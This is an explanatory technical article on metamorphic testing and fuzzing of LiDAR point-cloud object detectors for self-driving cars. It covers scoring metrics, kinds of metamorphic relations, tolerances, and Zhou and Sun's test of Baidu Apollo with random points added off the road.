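# Metamorphic testing and fuzzing of LiDAR point-cloud object detectors

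## Point clouds, object detectors and testing without labels

LiDAR, short for "light detection and ranging", measures distance with laser pulses. A LiDAR sensor on the roof of a self-driving car records the street as a 3D cloud of points. An object detector, today nearly always a neural network, uses that cloud to draw boxes around cars, pedestrians and cyclists. The software that plans braking and steering uses these boxes. If the detector misses a pedestrian and no camera or radar detects them either, the car may not brake for them.

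Engineers usually check a detector by comparing its boxes with boxes that people drew by hand. This is laborious and covers only labelled scenes. Metamorphic testing doesn't need labels. The tester changes a recorded scan in a known way, runs the detector on both versions and checks whether the boxes changed as they should. Fuzzing, the automatic generation of many random or semi-random inputs, supplies the changed scans. Testers used metamorphic testing on compilers and web search engines before they applied it to cars.

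### How a spinning LiDAR builds a frame

A spinning LiDAR carries a vertical stack of lasers on a rotating head. Soutullo, Yermo and colleagues (2025), in *ALICE-LRI*, set out the idealised geometry. The sensor has L beams, each at a fixed vertical angle φ, and takes H evenly spaced readings per turn, so that reading number h points in the horizontal direction θ = 2πh/H. For every pair of beam and step the sensor measures the range r, the distance to the first obstacle in that direction. The range and the two angles fix a point:

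x = r · cos φ · cos θ,  y = r · cos φ · sin θ,  z = r · sin φ

One full turn of the sensor makes a frame, which is in principle an H by L grid of ranges with gaps where no pulse came back. In real sensors, however, each laser sits in a slightly different place, and the manufacturer's calibration corrects the coordinates for this. Soutullo and colleagues show that angles computed from the corrected points no longer fall exactly on the grid, and that forcing them back onto it puts two points in some cells and leaves others empty, a problem for anyone who writes a tool for editing scans.

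The best-known recordings come from KITTI, a dataset that a German and American team collected around Karlsruhe in 2011. *Vision meets Robotics*, by Geiger, Lenz and colleagues, describes the sensor, a Velodyne HDL-64E that has 64 beams, a range of 120 m and a distance accuracy of 2 cm, and turns ten times a second. An average frame holds about 120,000 points (rounded to 100,000 on KITTI's *raw data* page). Each point consists of four numbers: x (forward), y (left), z (up) and the reflected intensity, which depends on how strongly the surface returned the pulse. The sensor sat 1.73 m above the road, so level road near the car has a z of about −1.73. Each sweep takes a tenth of a second, during which a car driving at 20 m/s covers two metres.

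Far objects receive few points. The sensor turns ten times a second and produces about 1.3 million points a second across 64 beams, so each beam measures about 2,000 points per turn, one every 0.18 degrees. (The finer 0.09 degrees in KITTI's description fits a head that turns half as fast.) The beams are 0.4 degrees apart vertically, according to the data sheet for Velodyne's *HDL-64E S3*. At this spacing, the back of a car 1.8 m wide and 1.5 m high receives roughly 1,200 points at 10 m and fewer than 50 at 50 m, because doubling the distance quarters the number of points. A pedestrian at 50 m receives about 15.

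Those figures assume that every pulse returns to the sensor. Dark surfaces reflect less light, and *Robust 3D Object Detection using Probabilistic Point Clouds from Single-Photon LiDARs* (2025) lists dark and distant objects among the cases where points become sparse or wrong and detectors lose accuracy.

Occlusion occurs because a LiDAR pulse stops at the first obstacle it hits. A parked van leaves an area behind it without points, and a child half hidden by the van has points only on the visible half. Even an object in the open has points only on the sides that face the sensor, so the detector has to infer the rest of the bounding box.

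### From points to boxes

A 3D box has a centre (x, y, z), a length, width and height, and a heading, which is its rotation about the vertical axis. Geiger and colleagues label no other rotation because they assume that road users stay close to upright. The detector adds a label such as "car" and a confidence score, and users keep only the boxes that score above a chosen cut-off. With a cut-off of 0.5, a tiny change to a scan can remove a car by lowering its box's score from 0.52 to 0.48.

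A point cloud is a list of points in no meaningful order, and the number of points varies from frame to frame. Ordinary image networks need a regular grid. In *Multi-sensor Fusion Perception Systems*, the paper on their test tool MultiTest, Gao, Ma and colleagues (2024) distinguish two ways to handle this mismatch.

Voxel-based detectors divide the space around the car into a grid of small, fixed-size boxes called voxels. The detector in *VoxelNet* (2018) turns the points in each voxel into one feature, a list of numbers that describes the voxel's contents. A convolutional network then combines neighbouring voxels into larger patterns, as it would with pixels, and a final network proposes bounding boxes. Because the grid has hard edges, a shift of a centimetre can move a point into the next voxel. The related detector in *PointPillars* (2019) uses upright columns instead of cubes and is very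 fast, with a reported speed of 62 frames a second from LiDAR alone.

Point-based detectors work on the raw points, using fully connected networks or convolutions designed for point sets. *PointRCNN* (2019) first separates the points into foreground and background and generates a small number of candidate boxes from the foreground. Its second stage converts the points to each candidate box's local coordinates and corrects the box. An object with only a handful of points therefore gives this kind of detector very few points from which to generate a candidate box.

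### Scoring boxes against labels

To compare a detector's box with a hand-drawn one, benchmarks mostly use intersection over union (IoU), the volume the two boxes share divided by the volume they cover together:

IoU(A, B) = volume(A ∩ B) / volume(A ∪ B)

Intersection over union (IoU) runs from 0 for boxes that do not overlap to 1 for identical boxes, and a small position error can lower it considerably. A car box 4 m long, 2 m wide and 1.5 m high has a volume of 12 cubic metres. If the detector places the same box half a metre too far forward, the two boxes share 10.5 cubic metres and together cover 13.5, so the IoU is 0.78. If the box is half a metre too far to the side instead, they share 9 cubic metres and cover 15, so the IoU is 0.6.

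Whether 0.6 is good enough depends on the dataset. Besides KITTI, two public datasets supply most of the recorded frames in this field. *nuScenes* (Caesar, Bankiti and colleagues, 2019) introduced 1,000 driving scenes of 20 seconds each, and *Scalability in Perception for Autonomous Driving* (2019) introduced the Waymo Open Dataset, which has 1,150 scenes of the same length.

| Dataset | LiDAR | Frames in the benchmark | A box counts as correct if |
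|---|---|---|---|
| KITTI | one, 64 beams | 7,481 for training, 7,518 for testing | IoU exceeds 0.7 for cars, 0.5 for pedestrians and cyclists |
| nuScenes | one, 32 beams | about 40,000 | its centre lies within a set distance of the true centre (0.5, 1, 2 and 4 m) |
| Waymo | five sensors | about 230,000 | IoU exceeds 0.7 for vehicles, 0.5 for pedestrians and cyclists |

The nuScenes rule of matching by centre distance reflects its sparser scans, which *Survey and Systematization of 3D Object Detection Models and Methods* (2022) puts at 34,000 points per frame. *Open-vocabulary 3D object detection with promptable segmentation* (2026) explains that this rule separates finding an object from estimating its exact extent, which sparse LiDAR often cannot support. Waymo allows for sparsity differently. According to *Benchmarking the Robustness of LiDAR-Camera Fusion for 3D Object Detection* (2022),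 it reports results by distance and places objects with more than five LiDAR points in an easier level than objects with at least one.

Average precision (AP) condenses the matches over a whole dataset into one number. Precision is the share of the detector's boxes that are correct; recall is the share of real objects that have a correct box. The evaluator sorts all boxes by confidence and works down the list, computing both values after each box. Precision tends to fall along the way while recall climbs. AP is the area under the resulting curve, which KITTI approximates at 40 levels of recall:

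AP = (1/40) · Σ p(r), for r = 1/40, 2/40, …, 1

Here p(r) is the highest precision that the detector reaches at recall r or beyond. Suppose there are four real cars and the detector returns five boxes that are, from most to least confident, right, right, wrong, right and wrong. Then p(r) is 1 up to a recall of one half, 0.75 from there up to three quarters, and 0 beyond that, because the detector misses the fourth car. The AP is (20 × 1 + 10 × 0.75 + 10 × 0) / 40, or about 0.69.

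KITTI used to average precision over eleven recall levels, starting at zero. *Disentangling Monocular 3D Object Detection* (2019) pointed out that a single correct box then earns one eleventh of the maximum score. KITTI's *Object Detection Evaluation 2012* page records the switch to 40 levels in October 2019, so older and newer AP figures are not directly comparable.

### Four kinds of wrong detection

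AP is adequate for ranking detectors, but it doesn't show a tester what went wrong in a particular frame. Wang and Su (2019), in *Metamorphic Testing for Object Detection Systems*, divide the failures of camera-based detectors into recognition, localisation and classification failures. Gao and colleagues adopt this scheme, split recognition failures into missed and false detections, and write down conditions for everything except wrong labels. In the table below, G is the set of true boxes, P is the set of detected boxes and τ is the IoU threshold. The last row gives the condition for wrong labels in the same notation.

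| Error | Condition | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Missed detection | some g in G has IoU(g, p) = 0 with every p in P | a cyclist beside a parked van receives no box |
| False detection | some p in P has IoU(g, p) = 0 with every g in G | a "pedestrian" box stands on empty pavement |
| Localisation error | some g in G overlaps a box in P, but its best IoU is no higher than τ | a car's box lies half a metre to the side, with IoU 0.6 and τ = 0.7 |
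| Classification error | some g and p have IoU(g, p) > τ but different labels | a well-placed box on a cyclist carries the label "pedestrian" |

The threshold τ determines which misplaced boxes count as localisation errors, so two studies may report different numbers of these errors simply because they used different thresholds. Gao and colleagues set τ to 0.5, and at that value the misplaced car in the table counts as a success. AP penalises a badly placed box more heavily than this scheme does, because it counts the box as a false alarm and the car underneath as missed.

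IoU also cannot detect a reversed heading. A car's box rotated by 180 degrees fills exactly the same space, so the IoU stays at 1 even though the car now appears to be driving the other way. None of the four conditions catches this error. Waymo and nuScenes measure heading separately, for this or a similar reason. *Multi-Modal 3D Object Detection in Autonomous Driving* (2021) describes how Waymo weights one version of its AP by heading and nuScenes reports an orientation error. A metamorphic test meant to catch heading errors also needs a separate check.

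### The oracle problem

Every condition in the table above requires G, the true boxes. A test oracle is any means of deciding whether an output is correct, and the oracle problem arises when no oracle exists or using one is impractical. The natural oracle for a detector is a set of human labels, but testers quickly run out of labels.

The nuScenes LiDAR makes 20 sweeps a second, of which annotators labelled two. *Scalable Scene Flow from Point Clouds in the Real World* (2021) notes that Waymo provides boxes at ten frames a second, which is a high rate for the field. KITTI's LiDAR records the full circle, but its labels cover only objects within the view of a reference camera, so cars approaching from behind are unlabelled. Human viewers also make mistakes, and by KITTI's own estimate they did not recognise about 2% of the boxes in its hardest category.

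More money would buy more labels, but only for recorded frames. A tester who wants to know how the detector would perform with a slightly noisier sensor, or with one more van at the junction, has no recording to label.

Fuzzing can generate test scans, but judging the detector's outputs remains a problem. A fuzzer starts from a seed, which is a recorded scan, and applies mutation operators, which are rules for changing a scan, such as adding noise or inserting a car. It can produce thousands of changed scans this way. A conventional fuzzer checks for crashes and hangs, which need no oracle beyond the operating system. If a detector misses a pedestrian and returns nine boxes instead of ten, it still finishes on time with well-formed output, so the fuzzer reports no failure.

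### Metamorphic relations

Metamorphic testing checks whether two or more outputs of a program are consistent with each other, so the tester does not need to know the correct output for any of them. Suppose a reader searches a library catalogue for books about whales and gets 500 results. It is hard to check whether 500 is correct. But if the reader then searches for books about whales published after 2000, every book in the second list must also be in the first, because adding a condition can only narrow a search. If the second list contains a book that the first one lacks, the catalogue has a fault.

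The rule that the second list must be a subset of the first is a metamorphic relation, a statement of how outputs must relate when the inputs relate in a known way. The search for whales is the source test, and the narrower search, made from it by a known change, is the follow-up test. A pair of outputs that breaks the relation is a violation. In symbols, if f is the program, x the source input and T the change, the relation R must hold between f(x) and f(T(x)).

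A violation shows that at least one output is wrong, but not which one. The extra book may belong in both lists or in neither. Satisfying a relation tells us even less, because both outputs can still be wrong. For example, a detector that never returns a box satisfies every relation that requires the boxes to stay the same after a change. Metamorphic testing can find faults but cannot rule them out, and it works best alongside an ordinary score such as AP.

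Metamorphic testing of a detector uses its output on the original input in place of labels. Wang and Su paste an extra object into a photograph, away from the objects already there, and require the detector to find the original objects as before. They ignore the detector's result for the pasted object, so an awkward paste does not by itself count as a failure. They treat the boxes from the original photograph as ground truth and require an AP of 100% against them, rather than identical boxes, because boxes shift slightly from one run to another. From 292,206 input images, they obtained 38,345 erroneous results across eight detectors. The failures they checked by hand were all recognition failures, with no wrong labels or badly sized boxes.

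The same substitution works for point clouds, and the four conditions apply unchanged when the source boxes replace G. However, a "missed" object is now a source box that disappeared from the follow-up output. If that box was a false detection, the follow-up output is better than the source output.

### The loop, step by step

1. **Choose a seed.** The tester picks a recorded frame, usually from KITTI, nuScenes or Waymo. It needs no labels.
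2. **Run the detector on it.** This is the source test. Say the output is three cars and a pedestrian.
3. **Change the frame.** A mutation operator produces a new frame whose relation to the old one is known. It might add a few stray points well away from the road, as testers of Baidu's Apollo driving software did in 2018.
4. **Run the detector again.** This is the follow-up test, with the same detector and the same settings. Now the output is three cars.
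5. **Compare.** A program matches the boxes of the two runs, typically by IoU, and checks the relation. Points away from the road should not make anything on the road disappear, so the lost pedestrian is a violation.
6. **Triage.** Someone sorts the violations. Could the changed frame occur on a real street? Was there really a pedestrian in the box? Would the loss have mattered to the car's safety, a question that some testers build into the oracle itself?

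The first five steps are automatic. *PointPillars* reports a speed of 62 frames a second. At that speed, a detector could process all 7,481 KITTI training frames twice, once as recorded and once changed, in about four minutes, excluding the time to make the changes. If one pair in a hundred broke the relation, someone would have to triage about 75 pairs, which would take much longer than running the detector.

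## Stating the relation: what must stay the same and what must change

Before running a test, the tester has to state how changing the scan should affect the detected boxes. Adding a few stray points beside the road should leave the boxes unchanged. Adding a car to the road should add exactly one box, and rotating the whole scene should rotate every box with it.

Most such statements share one form, which *DeepRoad* (2018), a paper on testing steering networks that work from camera images, gives for an arbitrary program p. If f changes the input and g changes the output, then for every input i:

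p(f(i)) = g(p(i))

The sine function has two simple metamorphic relations. Flipping the sign of the input flips the sign of the output, so sin(−x) = −sin(x). Adding a full turn to the input leaves the output unchanged, so sin(x + 2π) = sin(x). *MarMot* (2023), a paper on monitoring driving software with such relations, uses f to define the input relation and g to define the output relation.

Let D(x) be the set of boxes a detector returns for scan x, and let T be the change. T can act on boxes as well as points. If T moves every point a metre to the left, T(D(x)) is the old set of boxes moved a metre to the left. Two sets of boxes match, written ≈, if every box in one set has exactly one partner in the other, with the same label and nearly the same position, size and heading.

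| Family | Relation | Example of a change |
|---|---|---|
| Invariance | D(T(x)) ≈ D(x) | shift each point by up to 2 cm |
| Equivariance | D(T(x)) ≈ T(D(x)) | rotate the scene about the sensor |
| Inclusion | every box in D(x) has a partner in D(T(x)) | add points away from all objects |
| Insertion | D(T(x)) ≈ D(x) ∪ {b} | add a car whose box is b |
| Deletion | D(T(x)) ≈ D(x) \ {b} | remove the car whose box is b |

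Testers of camera systems use the same families of relations. *TigAug* (2025), which tests traffic-light detectors, requires the output to stay the same when the weather in a photograph changes, and to change accordingly when the lights move or switch colour.

A single change can require invariance in one part of a box and equivariance in another. In *Towards Requirements Specification for Machine-learned Perception Based on Human Performance*, Hu, Salay and colleagues (2020) consider objects that move within an image. Each box must move with its object, while its label and size must stay the same, and no detection may appear or disappear. *Rotationally Equivariant 3D Object Detection* (2022) points out that, under rotation, the heading turns with the object and the box keeps its shape. It therefore helps to write a separate requirement for each number in the box.

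An inclusion relation allows new boxes, so false detections pass the test. It suits changes where the tester can't say what the detector should report for the added material, since a clump of random points might resemble a bush or a person. *A Survey on Automated Driving System Testing* (2022) lists an inclusion relation for images. It also lists Zhou and Sun's relation for Apollo, under which noise points outside a region of interest should not affect the detection of objects inside it.

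Testers know the ground-truth box of an inserted object because they placed it. Gao and colleagues use the inserted car's true box as b, so their version of the relation also catches a detector that never returns a box.

Guo, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Generate Realistic Test Scenes for V2X Communication Systems*, pair insertion with deletion to test systems in which several cars share their scans. If the detector missed the deleted car in the source test, D(x) contains no box to remove, so the formula requires no change and the test doesn't report the miss. Requiring the number of boxes to fall by one would reveal the miss, but the tester would have to know that the car was there.

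The doctoral thesis *Validating Autonomous Driving* (Zhang, 2025) reviews six output relations that researchers identified for web services: equivalence, equality, subset, disjoint, complete and difference. A tester could apply "complete" to LiDAR by cutting a scan into left and right halves and running the detector on each. Together, the two outputs should contain the same boxes as the output for the whole scan, except for objects on the cut.

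### Rotating a scene by 30 degrees

Suppose the detector finds a car with its centre 20 m ahead of the sensor and 5 m to the left, at (20, 5), and a heading of 0.10 radians, or about 6 degrees. The tester rotates every point in the scan about the sensor by an angle α, anticlockwise as seen from above. The box should move as follows:

x′ = x · cos α − y · sin α
y′ = x · sin α + y · cos α
heading′ = heading + α

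For α = 30 degrees, or 0.52 radians, this gives:

x′ = 20 × 0.866 − 5 × 0.5 = 14.8
y′ = 20 × 0.5 + 5 × 0.866 = 14.3
heading′ = 0.10 + 0.52 = 0.62

The car should reappear at (14.8, 14.3) with a heading of 0.62 and the same label, size and height above the road. It is 20.6 m from the sensor before and after, so it still has about as many points as a real car at that distance.

The checking program should treat headings that differ by a full turn as equal. A 30-degree rotation changes a heading of 3.00 radians to 3.52, which some detectors report as −2.76, the same direction. Plain subtraction would give a difference of 6.28 radians, a full turn, and the program would report a violation where the detector made no mistake. To compare boxes by IoU, the program can rotate the follow-up boxes back by 30 degrees and measure their overlap with the source boxes.

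Ordinary detectors have to learn this behaviour. In *Transformation-Equivariant 3D Object Detection for Autonomous Driving*, Wu, Wen and colleagues (2022) explain that such detectors do not model rotation and reflection explicitly, so they depend on large networks and extensive data augmentation (training on altered copies of the scans). In *RIDE*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2024) rotated KITTI scans by random angles. With angles of up to 45 degrees either way, the usual range, the point-based detector 3DSSD and PointRCNN both scored an AP of 80.3 on cars of moderate difficulty. With angles from the full circle, 3DSSD scored 58.5 and PointRCNN 67.5. AP measures accuracy and does not count violations, but a detector whose boxes turned exactly with the scene would score the same in both tests, as long as every object stayed inside the area it processes.

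### What a violation proves

Write G(x) for the true boxes in scan x. Turning a scene turns the cars in it, so G(T(x)) = T(G(x)). If the detector is right both times, then:

D(T(x)) = G(T(x)) = T(G(x)) = T(D(x))

and the relation holds. A violation therefore proves an error in at least one of the two outputs, but the argument doesn't show which.

An experiment by Hu and colleagues shows both possibilities in one picture. They added imperceptible noise to a street photograph and ran YOLO v4, an image detector, on both versions. The detector labelled a sign "traffic light" only in the noisy copy, so the follow-up output was wrong there. In the same copy, it also detected a car below the sign that it had missed in the original, so the source output was wrong about the car.

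A metamorphic test can miss an error that occurs in both runs. For example, a detector that places every car half a metre too close to the sensor satisfies every rotation relation, because the error rotates with the scene. If the detector instead places every car half a metre too far along the sensor's forward axis, regardless of the car's direction, the expected and actual positions differ by 2 × 0.5 × sin(α/2) metres. This is 0.26 m for a rotation of 30 degrees and 1 m for 180 degrees. The larger rotation is therefore more sensitive to this error, provided that the relation still holds at that angle.

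### When the relation is not a true requirement

The argument above depends on the true boxes obeying the relation. Many plausible changes break that condition, and a violation then gives no information about the detector.

An inserted van may hide a cyclist completely. The cyclist's box should then disappear, even though the insertion formula keeps it. Gao and colleagues exclude any existing object that is more than 90% hidden after an insertion. Guo and colleagues require the inserted object to be less than 90% hidden from at least one of the cooperating cars. A percentage limit is crude because it ignores distance. When 90% hidden, the back of a car still has about 120 points at 10 m but fewer than five at 50 m. A minimum number of remaining points would be a useful second condition.

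Deletion has the opposite problem, because removing a parked van from a scan leaves an empty area behind it that the laser never reached. Without the van, the sensor might have recorded a child there, but the edited scan has no points on the child. The tester has to either fill the gap or accept a scan that no sensor would record.

Thinning a point cloud soon leaves too few points to identify objects. *Integrating Artificial Intelligence with Human Expertise* (2025) lists relations that ChatGPT proposed for vehicle perception. One is that varying the density of a point cloud should not fundamentally change which objects the system identifies, and another is that the system should still detect partially hidden objects. Both are false as stated. If the tester keeps one point in five, a pedestrian at 50 m is left with about three points, too few for anyone to recognise a person.

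These proposals don't specify a range for the change. Hu and colleagues define a robustness requirement as an exactly defined change, the range of values it may take, and a statement of whether each output should stay the same or change along with the input. They take the range from human perception, so the detector has to cope with any change that would not affect what a person recognises. For the street photograph, noise was invisible at variances from 0 to 0.067 according to an image-quality metric, but YOLO v4 made an error at 0.001. Their metric works on images, so a LiDAR tester needs a substitute, such as a minimum number of points per object. Some limit is necessary, because a tester who can increase the strength of a change indefinitely can eventually make any detector fail. *Real-World Perturbation Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2026) finds that changes to LiDAR data mainly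 reduce detection performance as their strength increases.

Rotation can move an object out of the detector's range. If a detector processes only the area up to 70 m ahead and 40 m to each side, a 45-degree rotation moves a car at (60, 0) to (42.4, 42.4), which is outside that area, so the detector is right not to report it. The checking program should therefore ignore source boxes whose rotated position is out of range. The AP figures from Wang and colleagues need the same caution, because KITTI's labelled objects are in front of the car and a half turn moves them all behind it. The more of these objects a detector discards as out of range, the less its AP reflects how well it learned rotation.

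A change can also produce a pattern of points that no sensor would record. Rotating the scan about the sensor's vertical axis is fairly harmless because each point stays at the vertical angle of its beam. However, the rotation can move points between the horizontal directions that the laser measures. If the sensor takes 2,000 readings per turn, this happens with a 30-degree rotation, which is 166.7 steps, but not with a 27-degree rotation, which is exactly 150. The misalignment should matter mostly to software that stores the scan as a grid.

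Turning a single car on the spot is worse, because after a quarter turn the side facing the sensor may be one the laser never hit, so it has no points. Moving a car without simulating a new scan is just as bad, because a car moved from 10 m to 50 m keeps about 25 times as many points as a real one would have there. Guo and colleagues therefore turn, move and resize an object by deleting it and inserting a newly simulated one.

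### How much deviation to allow

Exact equality doesn't work as a criterion because boxes drift slightly. Gao et al. and Guo et al. both warn that it would produce many false alarms, and both use a softer criterion derived from average precision. *DeepTest* (2017), which tests steering networks, lets the steering angle for a changed image deviate within the range of error that the network shows on the original images.

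A similar idea sets the tolerance for box positions. Suppose the tester accepts a position error of up to ε in any single box. The source and follow-up boxes may then be off by ε in opposite directions, so they can disagree by 2ε and both be acceptable. Only a larger disagreement proves that at least one of them is unacceptable. If the tester accepts errors of up to 0.3 m, the tolerance should be 0.6 m. A stricter tolerance can still reveal an unstable detector, but a violation no longer proves that either box is unacceptable.

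The same reasoning applies to IoU. A car box 2 m wide can shift sideways by 0.35 m before its IoU with the true box drops to 0.7, KITTI's limit for cars. If the source and follow-up boxes are off by that much in opposite directions, both just meet the limit, but their IoU with each other is only 0.48. A tester who requires 0.7 between them would report a violation. A pedestrian box 0.6 m wide reaches an IoU of 0.7 after a sideways shift of just 0.11 m, so a single threshold for all classes is much stricter for pedestrians than for cars.

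The check for lost boxes needs its own margin, so that a score slipping just below the confidence cut-off doesn't count as a lost car. With a cut-off of 0.5, a tester might count a car as lost only if its box scored at least 0.6 in the source scan and no matching box scores above 0.4 in the follow-up. Running the detector several times on the same unchanged scan also helps, because every tolerance must be at least as large as the variation among those runs.

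The violation rate can depend heavily on the threshold. In *Diverse Sequential Metamorphic Testing of Autonomous Driving*, Liu, Luu and colleagues (2025) tested three networks that steer from camera images. For one of them, Chauffeur, they applied the threshold to half the difference between steering outputs. On average, relations failed in 37.8% of cases at a threshold of 0.01, 22.0% at 0.02, 7.3% at 0.05 and 0.4% at 0.2. A violation rate is therefore of little use without its threshold.

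### Where relations come from

The rotation relation comes from geometry, and the rule that a van hides what is behind it comes from the physics of a laser beam. These relations hold for every detector, within limits set by the sensor's position and range.

Pham, Yang and Yang (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of LiDAR-based 3D Obstacles Detection*, use sensor manuals to decide how large a change a detector should tolerate. They move points by no more than 2 cm and remove one point in 10,000. A working sensor can produce errors of this size, so a detector's manufacturer can hardly call the test unfair.

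Relations can also come from traffic rules and expert knowledge. In *A Declarative Metamorphic Testing Framework for Autonomous Driving*, Deng, Zheng and colleagues (2020) let testers write relations as if-then sentences. One requires the car to slow by at least 30% when a pedestrian is added beside the road. Their software translates each sentence into a change to a photograph and a check on the output, which can be an inequality as well as an equality. From 942 road images and seven rules they generated 3,846 new images, on which three driving networks made 2,184, 1,314 and 941 abnormal predictions. The 64 drivers they asked to judge whether these predictions were really abnormal considered most of them meaningful.

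Traffic laws about when a driver must slow down don't specify where a detector should place a bounding box. Experts are more useful for testing a detector when they can identify which scenes occur and which mistakes would be dangerous, and some testers interview engineers to learn this.

Language models can propose relations quickly, as the ChatGPT list shows, but someone still has to do the slow work of finding the range within which each one is true.

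### Chaining several relations

A tester can apply several changes in sequence and check only the final result, but the expected result can depend on their order. If T rotates the scene and the tester then inserts a car with box b, the output should match T(D(x)) ∪ {b}. If the tester inserts the car first, its box rotates with the scene and the output should match T(D(x) ∪ {b}). With b centred at (20, 5) and a rotation of 30 degrees, the new car is at (20, 5) if inserted after the rotation and at (14.8, 14.3) if inserted before it.

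Chaining two changes saves a run of the detector because they need one follow-up test instead of two. In Zhang's review of research on such combined relations, one study found that their ability to detect faults depends on the individual relations and their order, and another found that they can be more efficient than testing each relation separately. However, an error from one change can cancel an error from the other, and the tester can't tell from a violation alone which change caused it.

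Small deviations can also accumulate along a chain of changes. If a tester applies ten changes in sequence, compares each output only with the previous one, and allows a deviation of 0.3 m each time, a box could drift by 3 m without a violation. The tester can detect this drift by also comparing every output with the source output.

Earlier relations for steering networks compared a photograph of a clear road with the same road in rain. Liu and colleagues used sequences that also compare changed inputs with each other, such as light rain with medium and heavy rain, or a red car ahead with a blue one. They wrote 75 relations of this kind, in 18 patterns, and applied them to 5,615 photographs.

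Testing several levels of a condition can show where behaviour changes. When four increasing levels of darkness were each compared with mild darkness, the violation rates for the network Rambo were 1.1%, 8.9%, 29.6% and 58.7%. A single comparison of dark with normal conditions would have missed that progression. The individual rates need caution, though, because the paper's discussion treats a change in steering under heavier rain or deeper darkness as the failure, while its table of relations assigns these cases a measure that requires the steering to change.

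The method would be easy to apply to LiDAR. A tester could remove 10%, 20%, 30% and 40% of the points on a car and record at which levels the detector's bounding box disappears. A box that disappears at 20% and returns at 30% would be suspicious, even if the tester didn't know how many points the detector should need.

### Relations as hypotheses

A tester may be unsure whether a relation should hold, because documentation is missing or the system is too complex to predict. Metamorphic exploration uses the same procedure, but the relation is only a hypothesis based on the tester's current beliefs about the system. A violation is then a reason to investigate, but as Zhang explains, it does not necessarily indicate a defect, because the tester may have misunderstood the system.

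Zhang's work on Apollo began this way. While exploring its perception and localisation modules, he and his colleagues found an apparent anomaly that turned out to be their own misunderstanding. He also describes a study of a clustering program in which two of the testers' seven hypotheses failed, revealing behaviour that the user manual did not mention. Exploration can also find real faults. Three hypothesised relations for Apollo's camera-based obstacle detector exposed many failures with relatively few false alarms.

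A LiDAR detector receives four numbers for each point, the three coordinates and the reflected intensity. A tester who assumes that only the shape of the cloud matters might set every intensity to zero and expect the same boxes. If the detector then misses half the cars, it isn't necessarily faulty, because it may have learned to use intensity. But the result shows that it depends on intensity, so the tester has a reason to test it on dark or wet cars, which reflect less light.

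## A complete first test: random points outside the road

On 10 March 2018, Zhou and Sun reported to Baidu that a few random LiDAR points beside the road could make its Apollo driving software fail to detect a pedestrian on the road. Apollo is open source, so they could run its obstacle detector themselves. Their article on the test, *Metamorphic testing of driverless cars*, appeared in *Communications of the ACM* in 2019.

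### The stages under test

Apollo's detector starts with a filter meant to remove buildings, trees and other background. According to Apollo's *3D Obstacle Perception*, a high-resolution map supplies the drivable area, called the region of interest, and the filter looks up each LiDAR point on a grid of 25 cm cells to decide whether it lies inside.

A neural network then works on a bird's-eye grid of 512 by 512 cells, each about 23 cm wide. The grid extends 60 m from the sensor in each direction. The software summarises the points in each cell as eight numbers, including the greatest height, the mean height, the number of points and whether the cell is empty. The network uses these numbers to estimate how likely each cell is to belong to an obstacle and where that obstacle's centre lies. The software links cells with a probability of at least 0.5 into clusters and discards any cluster with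 a confidence below 0.1 or fewer than three points. A box builder then fits a box around each remaining cluster.

Zhou and Sun tested the filter, the network and the box builder. They left out the tracker, which links obstacles from frame to frame, and type fusion, which smooths each obstacle's label over time. They also did not test radar or the software that merges radar with LiDAR.

### The relation and the test scans

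The test uses an inclusion relation. If O and O′ are the sets of obstacles that Apollo reports inside the region of interest before and after the tester scatters a few extra points outside it, then:

O ⊆ O′

This follows from Apollo's description of its filter. Zhou and Sun also give the physical reason that an insect 100 m away should not stop the car from detecting a pedestrian in front of it.

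The seeds came from an 8.93 GB file of demonstration data, which Baidu's engineers recorded on the morning of 6 September 2017 with a Velodyne HDL-64E, the sensor model used for KITTI. Zhou and Sun ran three series of tests, adding 10 points per frame in one, 100 in another and 1,000 in the third. For each series they picked 1,000 frames at random, ran Apollo on them, added the points at random positions outside the region, and ran Apollo again, which made 6,000 runs in total. They drew the height of each new point at random between the lowest and highest points in the frame, and its intensity in a similar way.

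| Points added | Pairs with fewer obstacles in the follow-up | Rate | 95% interval, if frames were independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 27 of 1,000 | 2.7% | 1.9% to 3.9% |
| 100 | 121 of 1,000 | 12.1% | 10.2% to 14.3% |
| 1,000 | 335 of 1,000 | 33.5% | 30.6% to 36.5% |

Apollo stopped detecting a pedestrian in one frame after Zhou and Sun added 10 points, and three cars in another after they added 1,000. It lost obstacles of all four types it reports (car, pedestrian, cyclist and unknown), most often cars. That count doesn't show that Apollo detects cars least reliably, because a type that appears in more frames gives Apollo more chances to miss one.

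### Counting boxes instead of matching them

To keep the program simple, Zhou and Sun compared only the number of obstacles in O and O′ and recorded a violation if O′ had fewer. They did not check whether each obstacle in O was also in O′.

A drop in the obstacle count always violates the relation, but the relation can also be violated without a drop. Suppose Apollo reports two cars and a pedestrian in the source test, and the same two cars and a non-existent cyclist in the follow-up. Both outputs contain three obstacles, so the pair passes even though the pedestrian is gone. The count also stays the same if the extra points make Apollo split one car into two clusters and it loses one obstacle elsewhere in the frame. The table therefore gives a lower bound on the number of violations.

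A lower count doesn't always mean that Apollo missed an obstacle, since it may merge two pedestrians walking side by side into one cluster, with one box around both. The number of cars also falls when Apollo still detects a car but relabels it "unknown". Matching the boxes by position and overlap would reveal the hidden losses and separate them from merged or relabelled obstacles, without extra runs of the detector.

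### How precise the 2.7% is

The intervals in the table come from Wilson's formula for a proportion p in n independent trials, with z = 1.96 for 95% confidence:

(p + z²/2n ± z · √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

Frames from one drive are not independent. At ten frames a second, a pedestrian whom Apollo barely detects in one frame is likely to be a borderline case in the next few too. The recording was also fairly short. If the file stores each point as four 4-byte numbers, it can hold at most about 5,600 frames of 100,000 points, or about nine minutes of driving. A thousand frames drawn from that recording would be about half a second apart on average.

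If the frames fell into groups of ten and the results within a group had a correlation of 0.5, the 1,000 pairs would hold as much information as about 182 independent pairs (1,000 / (1 + 9 × 0.5)). The interval for 2.7% would then widen to roughly 1% to 6%. The real correlation is unknown and may be lower, because Zhou and Sun drew new random points for every frame. Even a correct interval would apply only to the streets and traffic in this recording.

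### The missing control

Zhou and Sun do not report running Apollo twice on an unchanged frame. This control would show how often obstacles disappear for reasons unrelated to the added points. Neural networks can give slightly different results on identical input when a graphics processor adds numbers in a different order, and replaying a recording can introduce other differences. Apollo's *How to Run the Fusion Obstacle Visualization Tool* has users replay recordings at a tenth of normal speed when exporting sensor data, to avoid missing frames.

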